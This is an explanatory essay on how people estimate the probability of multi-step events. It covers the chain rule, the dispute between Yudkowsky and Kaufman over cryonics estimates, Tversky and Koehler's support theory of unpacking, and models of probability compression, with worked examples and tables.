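# Unpacking effects and probability compression in judgments of multi-step events

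## The chain of steps and the two suspected biases

One way to estimate the probability of a complicated event is to list the steps it needs, judge how likely each step is if the earlier ones succeed, and multiply. Suppose a family hopes to move into a particular house by September. The bank must approve a loan, the building survey must find no serious fault, and the seller must leave on time. The family thinks the loan has an 80% chance of approval. If it is approved, they think the survey has a 75% chance of finding no serious fault, and if both go well, they think the seller has a 90% chance of leaving on time. Their estimate of moving by September is therefore 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.90, or 54%.

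Forecasters use the same procedure for much larger questions, including in several estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe, such as one by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Two findings about human judgment are relevant to it. Describing an event's parts changes how likely the event seems, which psychologists call unpacking. People also tend to avoid probabilities close to 0 and 1 in favour of ones nearer the middle, which is known as compression. Critics suspect that the procedure produces estimates that are too low.

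### The chain rule and the basic terms

The family's arithmetic follows the chain rule of probability. For three steps A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The expression P(B given A) is a conditional probability, the chance of B in the cases where A has happened. The multiplication rule is a theorem that holds for any number of steps, whether or not they influence one another. Critics of the procedure therefore dispute the numbers people put in, and whether the event requires every step on the list, rather than the multiplication itself.

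Each step's probability must be judged given that the earlier steps happened, because multiplying the probabilities of the steps considered separately can give a very different answer. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins, and someone draws one coin and tosses it ten times. Each toss on its own has a 50% chance of heads, and multiplying those ten probabilities gives about 0.1%. The true chance of ten heads is 50%, because after one head the coin must be two-headed, so every later factor in the chain is 1.

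A probability obtained by multiplying conditional probabilities in this way is a stepwise estimate. A direct estimate is a single judgment of the whole event. The family's move is a conjunctive event, which happens only if all of several steps happen. A disjunctive event happens if any one of several alternatives happens. Missing the September date is disjunctive because trouble with the loan, the survey or the seller is enough to cause it, and its probability is the remaining 46%. The opposite of a conjunctive event is always disjunctive, so anyone can rewrite a list of requirements as a list of ways to fail.

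### Yudkowsky's charge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for listing many stages, multiplying their probabilities, and getting a number that is too small. One of his two examples was Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination (Fortune, 2016). Silver later said that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate (quoted in *We didn’t just get unlucky*, 2016). The other example was blogger Jeff Kaufman's *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011), which lists everything that could go wrong between signing up for cryonics (the freezing of a body after death in the hope of later revival) and waking up again. Kaufman's reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), quotes each of the three parts of Yudkowsky's charge.

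**People update too little on the earlier steps.** Some forecasters multiply plain probabilities when they should multiply conditional ones. Others know to use conditional probabilities but still adjust too little, because imagining four surprising events changes a person's mind less than seeing them happen. In an invented example, an unknown tennis player enters a six-round tournament. There is a 20% chance that she is exceptional and wins each match with probability 95%, and an 80% chance that she is ordinary and wins each with probability 40%. Her average chance of winning any one match is 51%, and multiplying six of those together gives just under 2%. Her real chance of winning the tournament is about 15%, because early wins are evidence that she is exceptional. After four wins, her chance of winning round five is 89%.

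**People leave out other routes.** A chain of steps covers one way of reaching the outcome. In the house example, suppose relatives would lend the money in half of the cases where the bank refuses. This raises the chance of having the money from 80% to 90% and, with the later steps unchanged, the chance of moving from 54% to 61%. Leaving out a route can only make the estimate too low, because including it would add the missing probability.

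**People give middling probabilities to every step.** If a forecaster is reluctant to write 98% or 99%, a long enough list of steps will bring the estimated probability of almost any event close to zero. Yudkowsky added that a motivated sceptic has a reason to keep lengthening the list.

Only the complaint about middling probabilities concerns compression. A forecaster who is willing to write 99% can still misjudge the tennis player by ignoring what four wins would reveal, or forget the relatives with the money. A stepwise estimate that turns out too low is therefore poor evidence of compression until someone has ruled out the other two errors.

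### How middling probabilities shrink a product

If each of ten steps should be given a probability of 99%, the whole event has a probability of about 90%. A person who stops at 90% for each step arrives at about 35%, so understating each step by nine points understates the event by about 55 points.

| Number of steps | 90% for each step | 95% for each step | 99% for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
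| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.6% | 37% |

A longer chain doesn't bias the estimate if the judge adjusts for its length. A step with a 90% probability can be split into ten finer steps of about 99% each, and their product is still about 90%. The product becomes too low if the judge gives each finer step the same 90% as the original step. Compression also lowers the product only when it acts on likely steps. If a forecaster assigns 15% to a step whose probability should be 5%, the product rises.

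A discussion under Kaufman's *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, from December 2012, contains an early form of this argument. One commenter pointed out that people who refuse to go above 99% for any step will give a process of one hundred steps no more than 37%. The commenter added that people who refuse to go below 1% for any route will give at least 63% to an outcome that any one of one hundred independent routes could produce.

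A chain can also lead to the good outcome, and then the same reluctance makes disaster look likely. *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a blogger's review of a book on AI risk, gives an example. Someone asks whether humanity will survive artificial superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027 given survival so far, and so on for a hundred years. Answering 99% for each year feels modest, but it implies a 63% chance that the superintelligence kills everyone.

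A long list of possible failures does not always lead people to a very low estimate of success. For the 2012 post, Kaufman asked a group on a bus about 24 possible causes of failure and combined each person's answers, including his own, into an overall estimate. The most hopeful of the six people gave answers that implied a 35% chance of failure, which requires an average success rate of about 98% per step. Kaufman's own answers implied a 1 in 1,500 chance of success. Much of the difference came from whether current freezing methods preserve enough of the brain, where he put the chance of failure at 95% and the most hopeful respondent put it at 0%. Kaufman remarked that people readily gave near-zero chances to failures they thought unlikely, and that a few questions accounted for most of the total. The six were acquaintances answering aloud, and one of them thought the group's answers had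 clustered because they had heard each other's.

### Unpacking is a separate finding

Yudkowsky had objected to Kaufman's list before he coined the name. In the comments on *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, he called it a "bias-manipulating 'unpacking' trick". He argued that as you divide a large category into smaller and smaller ones, the probability people assign to the total "goes up and up". He said he could use the same trick to make cryonics look almost certain, by lumping the failures together and listing the paths to success in fine detail.

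Unpacking means replacing a general description of an event with a list of its parts. The claim is that the list itself changes the judgment, perhaps by bringing to mind possibilities that the general description left out. Support theory, the leading psychological account, describes this in terms of the evidence that a description calls up. The effect can occur even when nobody multiplies probabilities. Compression, the separate claim about middling probabilities, concerns the number a person attaches to an event, and it can occur even when the event has no listed parts.

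The two biases are easy to confuse in Kaufman's case because of how he worded his questions. He asked about ways to fail, any one of which is enough, so the failures are alternatives joined by "or", and unpacking them should make failure look more likely. But he calculated the chance of revival by multiplying the chances of avoiding each failure, which form a chain joined by "and", where compression can distort the result. Kaufman himself mixed up the direction at first. He replied that the known effect ran against Yudkowsky's claim, then withdrew the reply when he noticed that his own list counted failures while a similar list by the economist Robin Hanson counted successes.

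### Two meanings of "biased"

A critic who calls stepwise estimates biased may mean that they are inaccurate. Events that forecasters put at 10% by multiplying the probabilities of the steps would then happen more than 10% of the time. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly claims that the approach "yields systematically low answers". Its author was 75% confident that the post's claims were largely correct.

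The critic may also mean only that a person's stepwise estimate differs from the same person's direct estimate. Suppose someone assigns 90% to each of ten steps, which multiplies out to about 35%, but answers 60% when asked directly about the whole event. The two answers are inconsistent, so at least one is wrong, but we can't tell which from the inconsistency alone. If events of this sort happen 40% of the time, the stepwise estimate is off by 5 points and the direct one by 20. If they happen 85% of the time, the stepwise estimate is off by 50 points and the direct one by 25.

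A stepwise estimate can be lower than a direct one because the direct one is too high. *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* quotes the blogger Bentham's Bulldog making this point. He puts the risk of extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6% using a chain of five stages, and writes that people often fail to multiply together all the probabilities an argument needs, but that "errors are possible in both directions". He calls this failure the conjunction fallacy, though the name usually refers to judging "A and B" more probable than A alone. In the 2012 discussion, a commenter similarly asked Yudkowsky how he knew that the estimate from the longer list was the worse one. Splitting categories raises the total and merging them lowers it, and only a comparison with actual outcomes can show which level of detail is correct.

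### Kaufman's reply

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* Kaufman accepted that careless use of the method can make an event look much less likely than it is, but denied that his own list made this mistake. In a footnote to *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities*, he wrote that each probability assumes that none of the earlier failures has occurred. For instance, his probability that his cryonics company goes bankrupt assumes that society has not collapsed. He saw only one serious route to revival, which was to scan the brain and run it as a computer simulation. He gave physical revival less than a 0.1% chance because the chemicals that protect the tissue from ice are toxic. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, since he had wanted cryonics to work and had fixed the odds at which he would sign up before he built the model.

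He conceded that it is hard to imagine having seen several surprising steps succeed, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He also acknowledged that his first version had suffered from something like the problem of middling probabilities. Its four entries for "other" causes of failure together gave a 75% chance of failing for reasons he could not name, as four entries at about 30% each would.

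Kaufman argued that writing out the steps protects against the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect plans to go more smoothly than they do. A written list also lets other people correct a single number. After a reader explained that a frozen body warms up slowly, Kaufman cut his estimate of the chance of accidental thawing from 40% to 5%. This change alone raised his estimate of the chance of success by more than half.

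Kaufman's broader complaint was that Yudkowsky had condemned a method based on two examples, one of which Kaufman disputed. He wrote that it would take many more to find out whether multiplying helps or hurts. He offered the example of the conversion funnel, the series of steps by which visitors to a website become customers. If 20% of visitors open a product page, 10% of those put something in the basket and half of those pay, the site sells to 1% of its visitors. Kaufman said that such estimates "do pretty well", and much better than guesses at the overall rate, but he gave no data. Funnels are also an easy case because a website's owner can count how many people pass each step and correct the estimate within days, while nobody has counts for revival after freezing. Good results with funnels would support multiplying measured rates, but they wouldn't show how well people do when they have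 to estimate every number by judgment.

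## How support theory explains the effect of describing an event's parts

Yudkowsky and Kaufman disagreed about whether a long list of failures had distorted the estimate for cryonics, but neither doubted that splitting a category can change how likely it seems. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler had already proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994), arguing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. A person can therefore give the same event two probabilities depending on how the question is worded, although the rules of probability allow only one.

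### Judged probability as a share of the evidence

Support theory treats each description as a hypothesis. Every hypothesis has some amount of support, which is the strength of the evidence that the description brings to mind. A person judging a focal hypothesis A against an alternative hypothesis B gives A its share of the total support:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The formula applies when exactly one of the two hypotheses is true. If A has support 3 and B has support 1, the judged probability of A is 75%. Only the ratio of the supports matters, so supports of 300 and 100 also give 75%.

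Support can come from statistics or from an impression. In *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997) give the example of a student named Jim. If Jim's personality fits the stereotype of an engineering student, the resemblance counts as support for the hypothesis that he is studying engineering. Researchers can infer support values from people's probability judgments or ask a separate group to rate the evidence directly.

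Swapping the two hypotheses in the formula gives B the remaining probability, so the two answers must add up to 100%, a property called binary complementarity. Brenner and Koehler (1999) report in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* that when people compare one specific possibility with another, their answers typically sum to about 100%.

The way researchers ask for probabilities may contribute to this result. According to *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty* (Windschitl, 2000), a numerical scale makes people divide 100 points between two hypotheses, which draws their attention to an alternative they might otherwise have neglected. Some researchers have reported sums that differ from 100%, but *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (2026) cautions that nobody has yet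 established how well those violations hold up across experimental methods.

### One question with a list, or a question for each part

Unpacking can take two forms. Implicit unpacking puts the list into a single question, such as "How likely is death from homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger?" Explicit unpacking asks a separate question about each part, and the researcher adds up the answers. If A1 and A2 are mutually exclusive and together make up A, support theory claims that:

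s(A) ≤ s(A1 or A2) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

Under the first inequality, which covers implicit unpacking, a list has at least as much support as the general description it replaces. Koehler and colleagues suggest this may be because the list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked, or because it makes those they already had in mind more prominent.

The second inequality covers explicit unpacking. The combined support for the parts is at least as great when people consider them one at a time as when they consider them together in a list. The 1994 version of the theory treated these two amounts as equal. Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky relaxed this in 1997 to allow for people who merge the listed items back into one overall impression, which loses some of the support.

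Because judged probability is the focal hypothesis's share of the total support, these inequalities imply that unpacking the focal hypothesis raises its judged probability and unpacking the alternative lowers it.

The usual example of subadditivity is about causes of death in the United States. One group judged the probability of death from a natural cause to be 58%. Other people gave 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attack and 33% for other natural causes. Those three categories cover all natural causes, yet their probabilities sum to 73%, 15 points more than the first group's estimate. The larger total is more accurate here, since more than nine in ten American deaths have natural causes.

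### A worked example

Suppose the family who hope to move by September have not yet estimated any of the steps when someone asks how likely they are to move in time. They think of evidence worth 2 for moving in time and evidence worth 3 for not moving in time, so they answer 2 / (2 + 3), or 40%.

Now suppose the question lists two ways of moving, with a bank loan or with money from relatives. Each has support 1.5, so the outcome has support 3 and the answer rises to 50%. The answer falls if the question instead describes the outcome as before and lists three ways of missing the date. If losing the money has support 2, and a bad survey and a late seller have 1.5 each, the support against moving is 5 and the answer is 2 / (2 + 5), or 29%.

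| Wording of the question | Support for moving | Support against moving | Judged probability of moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No parts listed | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| Two routes to moving listed | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| Three ways of failing listed | 2 | 5 | 29% |
| Both lists included | 3 | 5 | 38% |

The family knows the same facts in every row. The table uses the 1994 assumption that a list's support equals the sum of its parts' support. Under the 1997 revision, a list may have less support than that sum, so the answer could be anywhere from 40% to 50% when the routes are listed, and from 29% to 40% when the failures are listed.

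### Why separate answers add up to too much

The causes-of-death figures compare a whole with its parts, but subadditivity also appears when the parts cover every possibility. Brenner and Koehler use the example of someone judging, in turn, the chance that each of five films will win an Oscar. Each judgment compares one named film with "some other film", a vague description that packs the four competitors together and so loses some of their support. Suppose each film has support 1, and packing the other four together halves their total support from 4 to 2. Each film then gets a probability of 1 / (1 + 2), or 33%, and the five probabilities add up to 167%.

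The excess in the summed probabilities seems to come from packing the competing possibilities together. It typically disappears when people compare one named possibility with another, so Brenner and Koehler reject the explanation that people simply favour whatever the question names. Expertise does not remove the excess, since physicians and options traders show it too. Compression can also produce subadditivity, as in the model in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (2023), because pulling several small probabilities towards the middle of the scale raises their sum.

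Koehler and colleagues added a rule for how much support the packed alternative loses. They expected people to think less carefully about the alternatives when the focal hypothesis already looks strong. If a student seems a perfect fit for psychology, few people will go through the case for economics, politics and sociology one by one. They wrote the fraction of support that survives packing as:

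w = 1 − βs(A)

Here β is a positive number that sets how quickly the fraction falls as the support for A grows. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that four possible subjects each have support 1. The fraction is then 0.9, and each subject is judged 27% likely, for a total of 108%. If new evidence doubles the support for all four, the fraction falls to 0.8, each judgment rises to about 29%, and the total rises to 118%. All four subjects now look more probable, even though the evidence doesn't favour any of them over the others.

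Koehler and colleagues called this the enhancement effect. They tested it by asking 115 people at Stanford to judge the probability that a student was majoring in each of four social sciences, based on one course the student had taken. All but seven gave probabilities that summed to more than 100%. The totals were higher for courses typical of a social science student, such as statistics, than for untypical ones, such as modern physics.

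### What the theory implies for a chain of steps

Tversky and Koehler's theory describes alternatives joined by "or", but the steps in a stepwise estimate are joined by "and". Applying the theory to a series of steps is therefore an inference that the experiments on subadditivity do not test directly.

A list of the steps an outcome requires is also a list of the places where it can fail. The family's 46% chance of missing September divides into three mutually exclusive parts: a 20% chance that the money falls through, a 20% chance that the money arrives but the survey finds a serious fault, and a 6% chance that both go well but the seller leaves late. In support theory's terms, the list of steps therefore unpacks the alternative hypothesis, which is that the family misses September.

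What follows depends on what the family does with the list.

**If people read the list of ways the plan could fail and then judge the plan as a whole,** their estimate of success should fall. In the third row of the table, listing the ways of failing reduced the estimate from 40% to 29%. If the enhancement rule also holds here, the estimate should fall most for people who were confident of success, because they will have given the least thought to how the plan could fail.

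**They judge each way of failing separately and add the answers.** Their estimate of success should fall further still. Each question now compares one named failure with everything else that could happen, and packing reduces the support for "everything else". If it reduces that support by a fifth, losing the money gets 33% and the other two failures get 25% each. The total chance of failure is about 84%, which leaves 16% for success.

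**They answer a yes-or-no question about each step and multiply the probabilities.** The theory makes no general prediction about the product. "The survey finds no serious fault, given that we have the money" and "we move by September" are different descriptions, and the theory has no rule connecting the support for one to the support for the other. The family could put the chance of moving by September at 29% after reading the list of steps and still get 54% by multiplying.

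Each answer in a stepwise estimate can be too high or too low. Suppose that a full review of the evidence about a step would give support of 4 for success and 1 for failure, so that its probability of success is 80%. The probability that three such steps all succeed is then 51%. If the judge overlooks half of the evidence for failure at each step, because "it goes wrong" packs several problems together, each answer rises to 89% and the product to 70%. If the judge instead overlooks a quarter of the evidence for success, perhaps by forgetting one way the step could succeed, each answer falls to 75% and the product to 42%.

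Yudkowsky's complaint about Kaufman's list was that finer categories make the total "go up and up". This fits a person who reads a list of failures and then judges failure as a whole, or who adds up separate estimates for each failure. Kaufman did neither, since he multiplied the chances of avoiding each failure. His product may still have been too low, but that does not follow from support theory.

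Even when someone reads the list and then judges the whole event, the prediction depends on how that person responds to the list. Lists of steps usually mention successes, such as the bank approving the loan. One reader may think of reasons for the bank to refuse, as the inference requires, while another may remember the family's good credit record and become more hopeful. Support theory's inequalities do not predict which response will be stronger, because they compare a general description with a list of alternative ways the same thing could happen. A list that names the failures is a much clearer case of unpacking the alternative.

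### Amendments that let a list lower a judgment

The 1994 and 1997 versions of support theory do not allow a list to have less support than the general description it replaces. But some experiments have found superadditivity, in which people give the whole a higher probability than the sum of the probabilities they give its parts. In others, adding examples to a question made the event seem less likely. Researchers have proposed several changes to the theory to account for these results.

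In 2001, Idson and colleagues changed the basic equation so that people can treat the focal hypothesis and the alternative differently. In a simplified version, people multiply the support of whichever hypothesis is the alternative by some factor. Suppose that A has support 2 and B has support 3. If people neglect the alternative, with a factor of 0.8, they give A 45.5% and B 65.2%. These sum to 110.7%, so the judgments are subadditive. If they pay too much attention to the alternative, with a factor of 1.25, they give A 34.8% and B 54.5%. These sum to 89.3%, which is superadditive. The revised equation predicted people's probabilities from their ratings of the evidence more accurately than the original did. It also gives up binary complementarity, since the two answers no longer have to sum to 100%.

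Brenner and Koehler kept the original equation but looked more closely at the packed alternative. Instead of reducing its total support by one fraction, they gave each part its own local weight. For an alternative made up of B, C and D, the support is:

s(not A) = w_B × s(B) + w_C × s(C) + w_D × s(D)

In the house example, the packed alternative had support 3, while its parts had 2, 1.5 and 1.5. Local weights of 1.05 for losing the money, 0.4 for a bad survey and 0.2 for a late seller would produce the total of 3. The family would be thinking about the money slightly more than if someone had named it, and hardly at all about the seller. A list would then mostly help them remember the seller.

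A packed alternative has more support than its parts combined (superadditivity) only if the average local weight, with stronger parts counting for more, is above 1. A single local weight above 1 is not enough. Brenner and Koehler's model keeps the usual assumption that the average does not exceed 1. In their four experiments, the weight of a part depended both on the part itself and on the other possibilities packed with it, so a single reduction for the whole alternative is too simple.

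In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) challenged support theory more directly. They found that people gave lower probabilities when a question included an atypical example. They argued that people already interpret a general description in terms of typical cases, so listing a typical case adds little, while listing an atypical one makes people consider something with weak support. They also noted that Rottenstreich and Tversky had found the increase they predicted from implicit unpacking in only two of three tests.

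Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggested three possible changes to support theory. Some parts could have negative support, so that mentioning them counts against the hypothesis. Listing some parts could keep others from coming to mind. Or people could average the support of the parts instead of adding it. If a description brings to mind two cases with support 4 each, including a third with support 1 raises the total from 8 to 9 but lowers the average from 4 to 3. They thought that people might add when judging how often things happen and average when judging how closely something resembles a description.

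If people average over the listed failures, a sceptic could make failure seem less likely by adding far-fetched ones to the list. Yudkowsky's claim that further splitting always raises the total would then be wrong for a person who reads the list and judges the overall probability of failure. It could still hold for a person who estimates each failure's probability separately and adds them up, since even a far-fetched failure adds something to the sum.

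A rival account uses the mathematics of quantum theory without assuming that the brain is a quantum computer. Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos (2009), in *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'*, propose that considering one question can change a person's state of mind before the next. The probability of an event judged directly then equals the sum of the probabilities of reaching it by different lines of thought, plus an interference term. In one of their invented examples, a voter has a 67% chance of being judged a conservative when that question comes first, but only 50% when the judge first considers whether the voter is an independent, so the interference term is 17 points. *Quantum cognition beyond Hilbert space II* (2016) explains that a negative term gives subadditivity and a positive one superadditivity, so one mechanism can produce both. But unless other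 evidence fixes the sign of the term in advance, the account cannot predict whether a new list will raise or lower a judgment.

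## Why judged probabilities are pulled away from 0 and 1

In support theory, a description changes a judgment by changing the evidence that comes to mind. Research on compression looks at a later stage, when people turn that evidence into a number. Psychologists have long observed that people tend to overestimate rare events and underestimate common ones, with the smallest errors near 50%. Two models explain this pattern in different ways but arrive at the same formula for the average judgment:

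judged probability = (1 − 2d) × true probability + d

If d is 0.1, a true probability of 95% becomes 86%, 10% becomes 18%, and 50% stays the same. Average judgments can't fall below 10% or rise above 90%. In both models, the "true probability" is the answer the person would give with perfect recall or unlimited time to imagine cases. Someone with mistaken beliefs can therefore be wrong before any compression occurs.

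### Misread memories

*Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) proposes that people estimate a probability by counting remembered cases, and that they misread some of them. Suppose someone judging the chance of rain thinks back over 100 days, 20 of which were rainy. If she misreads one day in ten, she correctly counts 18 of the rainy days but also counts 8 of the 80 dry days as rainy, so her estimate is 26%. If 90 days had been rainy, she would have counted 81 of them plus one dry day, for an estimate of 82%.

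Rainy and dry days are equally likely to be misread, but when rain is rare the errors do not cancel out, because there are many more dry days to mistake for rainy ones than the reverse. In general, if a share p of the days are rainy and the person misreads a share d of each kind, she correctly counts (1 − d)p as rainy and mistakenly counts d(1 − p). Adding the two gives the formula above. Costello and Watts use errors of recall to keep the model simple, but stress that noise from other sources could also produce systematic bias.

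### Imagined cases and a cautious prior

*The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) presents the second model, which does not require any misreading. It suggests that people recall or imagine a small number of cases, N, and allow for the unreliability of a small sample. If someone remembers eight house sales, and the seller left on time in all of them, she would be rash to conclude that sellers always leave on time. She can make a better estimate by combining the sample with a prior, an expectation about probabilities that she held before considering any cases.

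In this model, the prior has the same effect as adding β successes and β failures to the count. If S of the N cases are successes, the estimate is (S + β) / (N + 2β). With β = 1, eight successes out of eight give 9/10, or 90%. Averaging over many samples gives the same formula as the noise model, with

d = β / (N + 2β)

With β = 1, a person who considers eight cases therefore has a d of 0.1, and one who considers two has a d of 0.25. To see what prior might be realistic, Zhu and colleagues looked at how often phrases such as "doubtful" and "likely" occur in a large collection of British English. The best-fitting value of β was 0.27. With a prior that weak, a d of about 0.1 would mean that people consider only about two cases.

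Zhu and colleagues regard this kind of compression as a sensible correction. If the prior is roughly right, it makes individual estimates more accurate on average, but it makes a person's estimates inconsistent with one another.

If the prior suited the steps in a chain perfectly, 86% of the steps that a person judged 86% likely would happen. She would underestimate some of those steps and overestimate others, but multiplying her estimates would cause no bias on average, provided that her errors on different steps were unrelated. However, the model assumes that people use the same generic prior for every kind of question, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a better prior is available when the subject of the question is clear. If most of the steps in a chain are in fact very likely, the generic prior makes the estimates for them too low.

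### Subadditivity without any unpacking

The formula also shows how much subadditivity compression can produce on its own. Suppose an event with probability p is made up of M mutually exclusive parts. Each judgment of a part includes a d, so the judgments sum to (1 − 2d)p + Md on average. The average judgment of the whole event is (1 − 2d)p + d. The sum therefore exceeds the judgment of the whole by (M − 1)d on average, as both Costello and Watts and *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* show.

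In the causes-of-death example, the estimates for the three parts added up to 15 points more than the estimate for the whole. Compression alone would produce that gap if 2d = 0.15, or d is about 0.075. But it would not explain why people put natural deaths as low as 58%. With a d of 0.075, a true probability of 90% would become 84%, so people must also have underestimated natural deaths for some other reason.

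If M parts cover every possibility, their judged probabilities add up to 100% plus (M − 2)d. The excess is zero when there are only two possibilities, because compression raises one judgment by as much as it lowers the other. Binary complementarity therefore follows from the compression models, whereas it is an assumption in support theory's basic equation.

### Tests using questions about the weather

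Costello and Watts tested their model with sums in which compression should cancel out. For any two events, probability theory requires that:

P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B)

In probability theory, P(A) + P(B) equals P(A and B) + P(A or B). Each sum contains two judgments, so compression changes both by the same amount. In the first experiment, 83 people estimated the chances of various kinds of Irish weather, such as "cloudy", "cold", "cloudy and cold" and "cloudy or cold". The two sums differed by an average of only 0.66 points on a 100-point scale. Yet in 49% of cases, the same people judged an "and" combination, such as "cloudy and cold", more probable than one of its parts, which is impossible under probability theory.

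The second experiment, with 66 people, used two balanced equations of this kind. One was off by 3.9 points and the other by 3.8 points in the opposite direction. Costello and Watts report a near-zero average for the two together, which looks better than either result alone because the errors cancel.

The unbalanced equations provide stronger evidence. When one side has one more judgment than the other, the model implies that the two sides should differ by d. Four such equations gave average differences between 22.5 and 26.5 points. Two equations with two extra judgments gave 48.7 and 52.7 points, about twice as much. These results suggest a d of about 0.25, more than three times the value implied by the causes-of-death figures. The pull evidently depends on the task, so no single value of d will suit every estimate.

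A stepwise estimate consists mostly of conditional probabilities, which the 2012 model did not cover. Costello and Watts later extended the model to include them. In this version, a person judging how often frosty days are icy first picks out the frosty days from memory, then counts the icy ones among them, and can misread the days at both stages.

Suppose a person remembers 100 days, of which 10 were frosty, 10 were icy and 8 were both, so 80% of the frosty days were icy. If d is 0.1, she recognises 9 of the frosty days but also mistakes 9 of the other 90 for frosty ones. Half of the days she treats as frosty were not frosty, and her estimate of how often frosty days were icy falls to 43%. In the Bayesian sampler, she considers only frosty days, so the usual formula applies and gives 74%.

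Zhu and colleagues compared the noise model with the Bayesian sampler by asking 59 people about closely related descriptions of English weather. One pair, "icy" and "frosty", covered rare weather, and the other, "normal" and "typical", covered common weather. They combined the answers in equations whose two sides should be equal on average under the noise model. Under the Bayesian sampler, the two sides should differ in one direction for the rare pair and in the opposite direction for the common pair. Seven of the eight tests showed the differences expected under the sampler. The sampler also best fit the average answers of 40 of the 59 people, compared with 18 for the noise model.

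Another experiment, with 84 people, used more weakly related pairs such as "cold" and "rainy". Its equations could not distinguish between the models, but the sampler fitted the average answers of 52 people best. When Zhu and colleagues fitted the full spread of each person's answers, the result depended on how many cases they assumed people consider. The sampler did better if they assumed at most 17 cases, but the noise model fitted more people in this experiment if they allowed 24 or more. They also point out that the noise model would give the same averages as the sampler if people thought directly of cases that met the condition.

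The evidence therefore gives some support for applying the linear formula to conditional probabilities, but it does not establish what causes the compression. Participants in these experiments also answered questions about weather, which people have seen on thousands of days. Nobody remembers a frozen person being revived, so someone judging the steps of cryonics has to rely on imagined cases.

*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* describes a further test. If people base their estimates on a few cases, their answers to a repeated question should vary most when the probability is near 50%, whereas in the 2012 noise model the variance is the same for every event. A prior should narrow both the range of people's average answers and the variation around those averages. Four experiments found this narrowing.

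### What these models do not explain

Neither model explains why naming examples within a single question changes the answer. "A bottle made of glass" and "a baby bottle or any other bottle made of glass" describe the same event, so the formula gives them the same probability. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* adds an assumption, separate from compression, that each case people think of tends to resemble the one before. A typical example starts them among cases that fit the description, which raises the estimate, while an atypical one starts them where few cases fit.

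A constant d also conflicts with the enhancement effect. If d were constant, the judged probabilities of the four subjects in Koehler and colleagues' test should have summed to 100% plus 2d for every course, but the total depended on the course. To fit this result, d would have to change with the evidence.

People also sometimes give extreme answers that the models do not allow for. When asked for the probability that something is water given that it is H2O, people almost always answer 100%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people may reach such answers by reasoning, without considering any cases. The same might be true of the person on Kaufman's bus who saw no chance that current freezing methods would fail to preserve enough of the brain. Forecasters who can rule out a failure by reasoning may therefore show little compression on that step.

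The 2012 noise model also cannot explain why, in some problems, more than half of people judge "A and B" more probable than A. In one famous problem, over 80% did. Costello and Watts attribute the highest rates to features of the task, and the later version of their model assumes more noise when people judge combinations. The basic Bayesian sampler does not explain the effects of question order.

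### The number of options on the list

Fox and Clemen report in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* that people's probabilities are pulled towards an equal split among whatever events the question lists, so the pull is not always towards 50%. This is called partition dependence, because the answer depends on how the question divides up the possibilities. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by giving every listed event the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know.

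One experiment asked people about the weather in the coming week. When asked whether Sunday would be hotter than every other day, they gave estimates biased towards 1/2. When asked which day would be the hottest, they gave estimates for Sunday biased towards 1/7. Both questions concern the same event, but the first encourages people to think of two possibilities and the second of seven. This effect is called partition dependence. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of a 2003 study by Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich, supported the effect but found it "more nuanced and context-dependent than expected".

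The compression formula extends easily to n listed options. A paper on how to reduce partition dependence, *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, similarly treats a judgment as a mixture of the support for an event and a prior belief. If the prior has weight w, then:

judged probability = (1 − w) × true probability + w/n

For two options, this is the earlier formula with w = 2d. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* implies that w should be larger when people know less about the subject, because they have fewer cases to weigh against the prior.

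Suppose the family hoping to move by September has a true 54% chance of doing so, and w is 0.2. If the question offers only "we move in time" and "we don't", they estimate their chance of moving in time at 53%. If it splits failure into losing the money, a bad survey and a late seller, there are four options, and their estimate falls to 48%. If it instead lists two ways of moving in time and one general category of failure, their estimate rises to 57%. This resembles the trick Yudkowsky described with cryonics, although here the number of categories alone changes the estimate, and nobody has to think of a new possibility.

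When the family judges each step separately, however, each judgment is pulled towards 50% regardless of the number of steps, because a question such as "Will the bank approve the loan?" has two possible answers.

### Three chains with the same amount of compression

The remaining calculations apply the formula to invented chains of events and do not come from the published studies. They set d at 0.1 for every judgment and assume that the true probabilities are known. The table compares the stepwise estimate, which multiplies the compressed probabilities of the steps, with a compressed direct estimate of the whole event.

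| Chain | True probability | Stepwise estimate | Direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six steps at 95% | 74% | 40% | 69% |
| Six steps at 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 11% |
| Three steps at 10% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 10% |

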